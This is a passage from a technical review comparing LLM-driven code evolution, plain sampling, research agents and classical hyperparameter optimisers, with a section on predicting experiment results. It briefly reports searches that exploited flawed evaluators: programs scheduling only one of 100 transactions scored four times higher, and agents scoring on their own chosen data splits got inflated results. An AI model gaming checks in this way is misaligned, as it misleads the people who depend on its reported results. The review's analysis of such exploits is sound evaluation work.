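The figure of 57 is doubtful as a count of trained networks. SPARK found its best network on its 57th proposal, but only 50–60% of its 100 proposals passed the checks. For all of the first 57 to have been trained, nearly all of the other 43 must have failed. If fewer were trained, the ratio would favour SPARK even more.

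A fairer test gave OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the same language model and the same number of proposals (100). OpenEvolve started from a network that scored 46.78%, but its final network scored only 32.54%. The search should not have ended with a worse network than it started with, which suggests that the scores are noisy or that this run went wrong. Across ten tasks, SPARK averaged 83.92% and OpenEvolve 68.30%. This gap is better evidence that SPARK's restricted edits help than the 28-fold ratio is.

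### Sampling without evolution

If a language model can already produce a good solution, evolution may not be needed to find it. The simplest control is to sample many programs from the model from scratch and keep the best. This is equivalent to random search in architecture search, except that the samples already reflect what the model learned in training.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this control and a second one on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In the second control, the model writes a batch of programs, receives a random selection of those that ran, and writes another batch. This control selects programs by score only when picking the final winner. Each method had $20 per problem, similar prompts with few hints, and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. ShinkaEvolve produced 500 to 800 generations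 of programs on that budget.

Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. The batch method beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so luck could have changed several of these results. The comparison is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve has no large advantage at this budget, but it can't establish which method is better. On the hardest problem, arranging as many spheres as possible to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, none of the three methods found an arrangement of more than 438. Mathematicians already knew of one with 592 before AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

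The problem setup mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482 for $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. In the circle problem, plain sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's score with 1,000 programs once the prompt included a function for computing the best radii.

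Starting with a more sophisticated program can also lead to worse results. When ShinkaEvolve began with tiny circles at fixed points, all three runs reached its best score. Two of the three runs that began with a more sophisticated program, which arranged circles in rings, ended with worse packings.

These mathematical problems are unusual because each trial takes so little compute. Gideoni and colleagues also used ten competitions from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, giving each method 24 hours on one GPU. They compared the controls with AIDE, a program built for such competitions. The batch method beat AIDE in six competitions, but plain sampling beat it in only three. AIDE and the batch method each beat the median human entrant in eight competitions, and plain sampling did in four. Earlier programs clearly helped the model here, even though elaborate rules for choosing them did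 not.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, applies the same kind of search to coding agents, which consist of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The machine picks an agent from its archive, has it rewrite its own code but not the language model, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work join the archive.

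Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine needs only test results. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. A test score is weaker evidence than a proof because it depends partly on luck. If an agent solves half of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of five percentage points. If 80 equally good agents took such a test, the top score would be about 12 points above their true ability on average. The reported gain is much larger than that, but a search could easily pick the wrong agent when the improvements are smaller.

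Gideoni and colleagues observed this problem in a related search. They compared methods for designing scaffolds, which are sequences of language-model calls that work together on a task. The scaffolds used a small OpenAI model to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 scaffolds, an older method called ADAS up to 90, and plain sampling 50.

All the winning scaffolds scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions used to select them. The score of a majority vote among several answers fell by only about five points, so harder questions explain only part of the drop. When the researchers tested the winners ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the scaffold found by plain sampling. None of the automatically designed scaffolds beat a majority vote among ten answers.

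Retesting every scaffold would solve the problem, but reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 tests of each question, over 20 times the usual number. Successive halving retests only the promising scaffolds, which takes far fewer tests. It produced a better scaffold, but one that only matched the majority vote.

### Reporting the best of many runs

Luck also affects whole searches, so two runs with the same settings can reach very different results. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that most published results are the best of an unspecified number of runs. Published searches also range in size from about 150 model calls in ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 candidates in one run of ThetaEvolve, a similar system.

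FunSearch is an exception because its developers reported how often it succeeded. With 4 successes in 140 runs, a single run has a 2.9% chance of reaching the target. Anyone who wants one success should expect to pay for 35 runs. If each run uses B trials and succeeds with probability p, then

expected trials per success = B / p

If each run succeeds with probability p, reporting only the trials in the successful run understates the expected number of trials per success by a factor of 1/p. For example, if a system uses 150 trials per run and succeeds in one run out of ten, it needs 1,500 trials per success on average.

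Picking the best of several runs also inflates scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 is 2.2 above it. A researcher who compares the best of 40 runs of a new system with one run of an old system will usually see a higher score for the new system even if the two are identical.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured this effect in three evolutionary systems. They ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. From the records of these 600 runs, they calculated the expected best score for any number of runs of any length. On a task called Cloudcast, which plans cheap data transfers between cloud regions, the ranking changed with the number of runs (scores in thousandths, higher is better):

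| System | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX is the worst choice for a single run and the best for 40, so a paper that reports only one of these results would lead readers with the other budget to choose the wrong system. The best way to divide a budget also differed between systems. With about 800 proposals on a task of assigning models to GPUs, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones.

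More runs also give the search more chances to find faults in the evaluator. One task asked for an order in which to process 100 database transactions as quickly as possible, but the evaluator did not check that a schedule included all of them. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs (5%) found programs that scheduled only one transaction, and these scored more than four times as high as any program that scheduled all 100. At that rate, 20 runs would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one such program.

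Xing and colleagues tried to make single searches more reliable. They gave each search 512 calls to small open-weight language models and repeated it ten times. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three points is as large as possible. When searches on this problem edited one program 512 times, some got stuck early, and the average score across all of them was 0.68, where 1 is the best published result.

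Their alternative, BaSE, develops ten programs in parallel and uses a bandit method to choose which gets the next call. Its best version averaged 0.87 on the Heilbronn problem, compared with 0.74 for ShinkaEvolve, but its standard error of 0.17 is larger than the difference. The results are clearer for a problem about spacing 16 points evenly. Reliably reaching a score of 0.95 took 485 rounds of editing a single program, 132 with calls divided randomly among ten programs, and 92 with the bandit method. Most of the reduction came from developing several programs instead of one.

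Prompts complicate these comparisons. Xing and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve's instructions for the circle problem recommend a particular optimisation library. Without that hint, simply editing the best program reached 0.9985 with one of the language models, almost the same as ShinkaEvolve's 0.9986. Differences in prompts may explain why papers rank the systems differently. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets, but Xing and colleagues found that it did worse than ShinkaEvolve in seven of eight tests.

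### Comparing methods by tokens

Plain sampling uses fewer tokens per program because its prompt contains only the task. An evolutionary prompt also contains the parent and parts of the archive, and it grows as the search proceeds. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved and colleagues calculated how many tokens each proposal used in the same kind of experiment, with 600 runs of the same three systems. A proposal took about 23,000 tokens in OpenEvolve, 27,000 in EvoX and 34,000 in AdaEvolve. A program from plain sampling took 4,000 to 6,000, about a sixth as many on average.

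The researchers gave sampling the same number of tokens as evolution and removed programs that exploited the evaluator. They divided evolution's score by sampling's score for each of the 15 combinations of system and task. Evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of them. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where it led by 23% to 28%. The pattern held for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks, but the size of the lead changed with a third language model.

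Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs made less difference than the paper's title suggests. After the exploits were removed, evolution's average lead over sampling was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. Removing the exploits mattered much more on the transaction task, where AdaEvolve's score fell from 5.06 times that of sampling to 1.02 times. Extra tokens did little for sampling because it had mostly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised its score by 0.00% on the circle problem and 1.37% on the Heilbronn problem.

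For the same reason, a small lead in score can mean a large gap in sample efficiency. On the Heilbronn problem, at 1.37% per doubling, sampling would need about 15 more doublings to make up a 23% lead, or some 30,000 times as many tokens. On Cloudcast, the last doubling added 3.63%, so sampling could make up a 5% lead with about 2.6 times as many tokens. On the circle problem, EvoX led by 4%, and more samples had stopped helping. These extrapolations are rough, but they show that the size of evolution's advantage depends on whether it is measured by score or by trials saved. The comparison also stopped after about a fifth of the evolutionary budget, while evolution was still improving.

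Which cost to count depends on the price of a trial. Suppose writing a fresh program costs s, writing an evolved one costs 6s, and evolution needs half as many candidates for the same score. Evolution is then cheaper when

c + 6s < 2(c + s), which means c > 4s

In most of the mathematical tasks, running a program takes very little compute, so sampling would use less compute overall than evolution under these assumptions. If each trial trains a network for hours, c is far greater than 4s and evolution would use less. Total compute is then nearly proportional to the number of trials.

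*FrugalEvo* proposes a measure that accounts for speed as well as the final result. The measure is the area under the curve of the best score so far against the money spent on the language model, up to a fixed budget. A system that finds good programs early gets a higher value than one that reaches the same score only at the end.

### LEVI

Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that a better-designed search can replace a larger language model. The system first asks for a series of programs that differ from each other, and keeps even the weak ones. A small model then writes about 90% of the edits. Periodically, the system gives a larger model good programs from several families and asks for one that belongs to none of them.

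In the main test of efficiency, LEVI, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a system called GEPA each had three runs of 750 successful trials with the same small language model. On the transaction task, LEVI passed the final score of every other system within about 50 trials, which gives the claimed 15-fold advantage (750/50). On a task about using cheap but unreliable cloud computers, LEVI was near its best score after about 50 trials, while OpenEvolve needed over 600 to come close.

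This result is stronger than LEVI's comparisons with published scores because every system used the same model. In those earlier comparisons, LEVI's runs cost $4.50 on most tasks, while the other systems used different models and cost $15 to $30 per run. Averaging three runs also avoids reporting only the best one. But the trial count leaves out programs that failed, and the 15-fold figure compares LEVI only with other evolutionary systems, not with plain sampling, which has been found to do nearly as well in many cases.

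The transaction task also uses the benchmark suite in which Oved and colleagues found the incomplete evaluator. Nobody has published a check of LEVI's winning programs for skipped transactions, but its best published score, 4,464, is some evidence against skipping. It corresponds to a total processing time of 223 units, which is close to the 227 of the best program that *Evolution or Illusion?* found to schedule every transaction and far above the 46 of the program that skipped 99 out of 100.

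Most of LEVI's advantage seems to come from its first step, which asks a language model for many different programs before editing any of them. When Tanveer removed these varied starting programs, the score on the transaction task fell from 68.3 to 62.8. On the cloud-computer task it fell from 50.2 to 42.3, about the level of the original program. This first step is close to what the sampling controls do. The larger model helped less consistently. It helped a great deal on a load-balancing task, but LEVI did slightly better without it on the transaction task.

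LEVI saves money by having a cheap model write many edits, and Tanveer acknowledges that this can require more trials. LEVI could therefore be a poor choice for designing networks, where training takes most of the computation. *EvoAlloc* (2026) instead has an agent learn which candidates to run in full trials. It reports matching the performance of existing methods with 59% to 82% fewer full trials and 61% to 89% fewer tokens, although its benchmarks cover coding and agent design rather than training networks.

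## Research agents compared with classical optimisers

A research agent has more freedom than the language model in AlphaEvolve because it decides what to try next as well as writing the code. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small public project in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Engineers have long tuned training programs with statistical optimisers, which contain no knowledge of language models. Comparing autoresearch with these optimisers can test whether an agent's knowledge saves trials.

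### Karpathy's autoresearch

The agent edits one file, train.py, which contains the network, its settings and the training loop. It may not change a second file, which supplies the data and the scoring. Each trial trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, then scores it in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on text (lower is better). If the score improves, the edited file becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent discards the edit and tries another. This procedure is a form of mutation and selection that keeps only the best candidate, with a language model writing the mutations.

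Every trial runs for five minutes, so an edit can improve the score by speeding up training or by helping the model learn more from each example. Scores also depend on the GPU, since a faster one processes more text in that time.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) report Karpathy's result as about 0.978 bits per byte, for a model with about 50 million parameters, after fewer than 100 trials on an H100. The unedited program scored about 0.991 on their own, slightly different hardware, so the gain was roughly 1.3%.

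### TPE and CMA-ES

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a form of Bayesian optimisation. It splits past trials into a good group, such as the best tenth, and the rest, then estimates how often each value of a setting occurs in the good group, l(x), and in the rest, g(x). TPE draws candidates from l and runs the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). Suppose 6 of 10 good trials used a learning rate in a certain range, and only 9 of the other 90 did. The ratio there is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so TPE will often return to that range. In its basic form, TPE treats each setting separately, so it can miss values that work well only in combination.

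CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) handles combinations explicitly. It draws each candidate from a bell-shaped cloud of points,

x = μ + σ·z, with z drawn from N(0, C)

where μ is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size and C a matrix that describes its shape. After each batch of trials, CMA-ES moves μ towards the best candidates and stretches C along the directions in which they lay. It enlarges σ when successive moves of the centre point the same way and shrinks it when they cancel out. If large batches do well only with high learning rates, the cloud becomes long and thin along that diagonal. With 13 numerical settings, C has 91 distinct entries to estimate, so the shape takes many trials to learn.

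### Nine methods with 24 GPU-hours each

Ferreira and colleagues tested nine methods on the autoresearch task. Each method had three runs, and each run had 24 hours of training time on one H200 GPU. The researchers defined the optimisers' search space with a script that collected every constant named in capital letters in train.py. The script found 14 hyperparameters, the settings a programmer fixes before training. They include the number of layers, the batch size, four learning rates and the pattern of long-range and short-range attention. The researchers set the permitted ranges by hand.

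Four methods were classical: TPE, CMA-ES, random search and SMAC, which uses a random forest as its surrogate. Four relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which the model acts as the surrogate. The third was an agent that read the trial history and chose values for the 14 settings, and the fourth was an agent that rewrote train.py freely, as in Karpathy's original. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

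| Method | Language model | Best bits per byte (mean ± s.d.) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
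| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent choosing settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Classical methods found equally good settings about four times as fast as the agent that edited code using Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Opus 4.6 trailed the classical method TPE by 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of that difference, which is best read as a tie, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 does not match the classical methods. Opus 4.6 and TPE each improved on the starting program by nearly four times as much as random search did.

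The agent that chose settings came last because it hardly explored. Its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh as long as TPE's. This is weaker evidence against language models than it looks, because Ferreira and colleagues report this agent only with Qwen models and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. They used Opus 4.6 only for the code-editing task and as part of Centaur.

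### Running out of memory

A candidate crashes within 30 seconds if it needs more memory than the GPU has. Ferreira and colleagues recorded each crash as a score of 100, far worse than any real result, to steer the optimisers away from such candidates. They argue that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying varied candidates.

Their numbers only partly support this. Crashes used little of the budget, so random search still completed about 250 full trials, compared with 282 for TPE. SMAC crashed more than twice as often as CMA-ES but scored slightly better, and the agent that almost never crashed came last. The crash rate is more useful as a sign of whether a method learns from its failures, as TPE and CMA-ES evidently did. The original LLAMBO had its past crashes in the prompt but still crashed in 48% of trials, not much less than random search. The later version crashed in 61%, but this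 is weak evidence about the model's memory because that version hides failed trials from it.

Agents that edit code run out of memory less often when they use a stronger model. The crash rate was 19% with a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12% with the 27-billion-parameter version and 5% with Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, failed in 87% to 94% of its trials, mostly because of errors in its code.

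### Centaur

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a candidate for every trial, but on 30% of trials a language model may replace it. The model's prompt contains CMA-ES's mean μ, step size σ and covariance matrix C, along with the five best candidates so far and the last 20 trials. CMA-ES then learns from the result, whichever of the two chose the candidate.

One replacement shows what the model adds. CMA-ES had proposed a batch of 61 examples and long-range attention in every layer. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. It also raised one of the learning rates. The new configuration got the best score in that run up to that point. CMA-ES could only have learned the value of these choices by trying them.

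Centaur with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive with three runs each. It's unclear how much of this depended on Opus. When the 0.8-billion-parameter model handled 10% of trials instead of 30%, Centaur averaged almost the same score, 0.9744, over two runs. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues break down, the model chose 32% of the candidates and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those of CMA-ES. The model's main benefit may have been more consistent results. CMA-ES alone had the best single run among the classical methods (0.9741) but also one as poor as 0.9829, while Centaur's runs ended close together. When the model handled 80% of trials, the results were worse than with CMA-ES alone.

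The comparison counts only training time. At $2.50 an hour, a five-minute trial costs about 21 cents, so an agent that spends 21 cents on tokens per edit doubles the cost of the search, while TPE's calculations cost almost nothing. If the two tie at equal GPU time, TPE is therefore cheaper overall. The study also covers only one task, and Anthropic has since released several models stronger than Opus 4.6.

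### Auto-Research Arena

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result with the same training program. It replaces the single goal of a lower error with nine separate goals, such as fewer parameters, less training time or less memory per user request. A candidate qualifies if it scores below 1.05 bits per byte, a limit slightly worse than the starting program's score, and stays within limits on other resources. Each search gets up to 100 experiments, including crashes, and each experiment trains for up to ten minutes on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU.

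The researchers tested six agent systems with Claude Opus 5 and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TPE, restricted to a fixed list of settings, competed only in the Opus 5 group. It came last on all nine goals, of which five appear here:

| Goal (lower is better) | Starting program | TPE | Sequential Search | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Training time to reach the quality limit (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |
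| Training operations per token (millions) | 239 | 100 | 57 | 52 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Memory per request (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 | 1 |

Sequential Search is the simplest of the agent systems and the closest to Karpathy's. It keeps one program, tries one modification at a time and adopts it if it qualifies and improves the target. Chen and colleagues ranked the systems by Elo ratings, which turn pairwise results into a single scale. Sequential Search came second with both language models. It beat Heuresis, which keeps an archive of varied programs, and Arbor, which maintains a tree of hypotheses.

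AutoScientists, a team of cooperating agents, came first with Opus 5 and fifth of six with Astra. With Astra, it used only 30 experiments per goal on average, and Arbor used 15, while Sequential Search used all 100. The ranking therefore depends on when a system stops as well as how good its ideas are. Each candidate had only one training run, so small differences between systems mean little.

Systems that reach the same final score can differ widely in sample efficiency. With Opus 5, four systems cut the training time to 270 seconds, but it took them 12, 39, 50 and 99 experiments.

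### Why the two studies disagree

TPE is a general-purpose optimiser. The list of settings it searched was specialised for the original task, although Chen and colleagues explain its result by saying that TPE itself was. Every candidate on that list is the same program with different constants, so TPE can make the network shallower or narrower but can't propose a new mechanism. The agents, for example, replaced eight separate layers with one stored layer that the network applies eight times, with small learned adjustments at each depth, a design that no choice of constants produces.

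The size of the advantage depends on the goal. For memory per request, the agents could change what the model stores while it generates text. Storing the test's 2,048 tokens at two bytes each would take 4 KiB, so a program that needs 1 KiB must discard most of the text, which the rules allow as long as the error stays below the limit. New mechanisms apparently helped much less with the original goal of a lower error after five minutes. Opus 4.6 could edit anything but only matched TPE, and Centaur beat both while changing only the 14 settings.

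The newer models are the other likely reason. Opus 5 and Astra are considerably stronger than Opus 4.6, and code editing improved with model strength in Ferreira and colleagues' tests. TPE also had only 100 trials in the Arena, a third as many as before. But on the parameter goal it stopped improving well before the end, which suggests that its search space limited it more than the number of trials did. Neither study tested Opus 5 choosing values for the 14 settings or Opus 4.6 working on the Arena's goals. Those two experiments would help separate these explanations.

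The two results are compatible in practice. For improving a training program, an optimiser is the cheaper tool when the good designs differ only in their constants, while an agent is worth the cost of its tokens when the improvement has to come from new code. Ferreira and colleagues suggest combining CMA-ES with an agent that edits code, so that the list of settings can change during the search, but they did not try it.

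### From ten minutes to an hour

Chen and colleagues tested whether the gains from ten-minute trials lasted by retraining six winning programs from scratch for an hour alongside the starting program. At 30 minutes the winners were well ahead, and one had reached a score of 0.9593 (lower is better) with 43% fewer tokens than the starting program needed. By 60 minutes all six had fallen behind, with scores from 0.9365 to 0.9765 against the starting program's 0.9295. This is probably because the search had tuned their learning-rate schedules for short runs, so their learning rates had fallen to almost nothing by then. In the program that used 43% fewer tokens, the rate reached its minimum after about 27 minutes.

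The ideas in those programs held up better than the programs themselves. Chen and colleagues collected the discoveries from all the goals into a library and gave it to an agent that searched for the design with the lowest error after an hour of training. The best design had an error of 0.9112, with as many parameters as the starting program. For the same amount of computation, its training loss was 2.544 instead of 2.617.

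That improvement came from a new search with 305 valid candidates, each trained for up to an hour, not from simply adding the discoveries together. None of the 56 candidates in the first round beat the starting program. For instance, applying the same layer component twice made the model worse, while two independent half-width components were part of the winning design. Overall, 203 candidates beat the starting program, so luck in a single run can't explain the gain. But Chen and colleagues don't report a search of the same size without the library, which might have found much of the improvement anyway.

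### Repeated bugs and unused analysis

An agent that learns from its records should need fewer trials as those records accumulate. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* with AIDE and ML-Master, two agents that search a tree of programs. They ran the agents with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on nine tabular prediction tasks and gave each run two hours.

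In AIDE, 46% of the programs hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run. When a program crashes, AIDE passes the error message only to the next program on that branch, so other branches repeat the mistake. Au and colleagues added a shared list of failed commands and working replacements to every prompt. Repeated bugs fell to 7.8%, and the share of programs that ran without error rose from 55% to 79%. Runs with a gold-medal score rose from 22 to 38 out of 90. The language model stayed the same, so much of the wasted compute came from the software around it.

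Instructions to tune hyperparameters more thoroughly also seemed to help AIDE, with gains of up to 0.388 on one task. Only six of the ten ordinary runs on that task produced a valid result, averaging 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero lowers the average to 0.581, a drop equal to the reported gain. The same calculation reproduces the reported gain of 0.218 on another task. Most of the benefit on these two tasks therefore seems to come from fewer failed runs, and better tuning probably contributed little.

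Au and colleagues also inserted a deliberately misleading data analysis into the prompts. AIDE acknowledged the analysis in 21% of cases, and it affected AIDE's choice of input variables in 5%. Au and colleagues take this as a sign that agents don't use analysis. But these agents' standard prompts tell them not to explore the data, and ignoring a bad analysis is the right decision. A test with a correct and useful analysis would be more informative.

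### Hypotheses before each trial

Perhaps agents would learn more if they had to reason like scientists. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that writes down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each trial, then compares the prediction with the result. It was asked to write a program that finds short DNA patterns where proteins bind. Its program was more accurate than a standard tool and 11 times as fast.

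Smith then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. He ran each version ten times, with 15 trials per run, using GLM-4.7, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full procedure reached an average score of 0.794. Picking the best of 15 programs that the same model wrote independently would give 0.846 on average, using about a seventh of the tokens. A minimal loop, in which the model saw only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and its last attempt, reached 0.890.

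The agent's written predictions were poor. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of scores fell inside the range the agent had predicted, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. The predictions didn't improve during a run, although the agent had a record of its earlier errors.

On 53 datasets held out from the search, the best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, compared with 0.874 for the minimal loop and 0.876 for independent sampling. The minimal loop no longer led, which suggests that it had partly adapted to the 15 cases used for scoring. Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selection and remixing. That is a lot to infer from one model and one task, but the result agrees with Gideoni and colleagues' finding that plain sampling was hard to beat on the mathematical problems they tested.

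### Sharing results between parallel trials

Sampling does much worse in machine-learning competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent from Meta on 30 Kaggle competitions. The agent's eight workers each have their own GPU and store their programs and scores in a shared database. When a worker finishes, it takes one or two good programs from the database and tries to improve on them. The main measure is the percentage of human entrants the agent would have beaten.

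After 72 hours, eight GPUs without sharing, where every worker always started from scratch, reached a score of 65.2%. One GPU with access to its past results reached 63.5%, and eight GPUs with sharing reached 76.0%. In these tasks, access to past results helped about as much as seven extra GPUs, presumably because a good entry combines many improvements that no model gets right in one attempt.

Sharing also let parallel trials use compute well. After 24 GPU-hours (three hours on eight GPUs or a day on one), the eight-GPU version led the one-GPU version by 3.1 points, and after 144 GPU-hours it led by 7.5. A single worker can spend a long time refining one mediocre approach, while eight workers start with more varied programs. Fewer workers may be enough, since four GPUs came within a point of eight after a day.

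Earlier studies had found that such agents get worse if they run for too long, and blamed overfitting, in which the agent selects programs that suit the validation data used for scoring but do badly on new data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the problem by letting agents measure their own programs on data splits of their choice. The score was 56.8% after one day and 56.3% after three. When they fixed the splits, hid the answers and did the scoring outside the agent's reach, the score rose from 71.8% after one day to 76.0% after three.

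Choosing the final entry by its score on untouched data made almost no difference, though it should have helped considerably if the agents had been memorising the validation data. The researchers therefore attribute the earlier decline to unreliable measurement, such as lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect scores. Their fix changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, and it doesn't rule out overfitting in other tasks. In one of Smith's runs, the score on the 53 unused datasets fell from 0.844 to 0.699 as the agent kept optimising for the 15 available to it.

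## Predicting an experiment's result before running it

Research agents can write ideas much faster than they can test them. An agent that could predict which ideas would fail could skip testing them and use the compute for better ones. Surrogates make such predictions within one search space, usually after researchers have trained many networks from that space. A language model can read any proposal written in words or code, so it can judge an idea even when nobody has tried anything like it in the same setting. Since 2025, several groups have measured how accurate these judgements are.

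### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can predict which of two research ideas works better. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and compared them using only results reported in the same paper. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. A search program also gave the model summaries of related older papers.

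The fine-tuned system chose correctly in 77% of pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning reached about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got no credit if its answer changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, so a score of 52% may reflect some real ability, although Wen and colleagues call it no better than guessing.

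Papers usually report that their own idea beat the alternatives, so a model could score well just by spotting which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas made little difference. They also had a language model suggest 289 superficial features, such as more complex mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81% when such a feature favoured the winning idea and 69% when it favoured the losing one. The system therefore seems to respond to these features without depending on them.

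Tests against people and on unpublished work were small. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs about language processing. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert on each topic afterwards raises the human score to 60%. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that smaller fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas, but they have not yet measured how much this helps anyone decide what to work on.

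Zheng and colleagues had models compare finished programs instead of ideas, using 18,438 pairs drawn from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks. The better model's accuracy was 61.5%. Favouring the more complicated program was right only 50.8% of the time, so that rule does not explain the model's accuracy. In a smaller test, the model scored 56.7% when it saw only the task and the code, and 61.3% when it also saw a written report on the data. With a report on the wrong dataset it scored 56.8%, so the gain came from the report's content and not just from a longer prompt.

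Running both programs and picking the one with the higher validation score identified the better program on the hidden test data in only 72.2% of pairs. Prediction takes seconds and improves on guessing by about half as much as running the programs, which takes hours. But it works less well on longer lists. The model picked the best of five programs 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

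A weak predictor can still speed up an agent. At each improvement step, Zheng and colleagues' ForeAgent writes ten candidates, has the model compare them in pairs, and runs only the winner. AIDE, another agent, writes and runs one candidate at a time. On five scientific tasks with the same coding model, ForeAgent reached its best results in a sixth of the time AIDE needed, and its ranking against human entrants was 6% better. Running a wrongly chosen candidate takes about as much time as running an arbitrary one, so any accuracy above chance is a gain, apart from the extra tokens used to write and compare candidates.

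### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to estimate how much an idea would help, which a choice between two ideas does not show. They used eight past Kaggle competitions, including predicting taxi fares and recognising dog breeds, and started each from a program that would rank near the middle of the human entrants.

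For each task, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 each proposed and implemented four changes to the starting program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 gave usable data. Half the requests were for an improvement, and half were for a change that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith but that would make the score worse. Each program ran once, for at most 15 minutes.

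The five models then saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code changes, and predicted the new score. To combine results across tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task. Their main measure is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. It is 1 if predictions and outcomes lie exactly on a line and 0 if they are unrelated.

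| Model | R² | Correct direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
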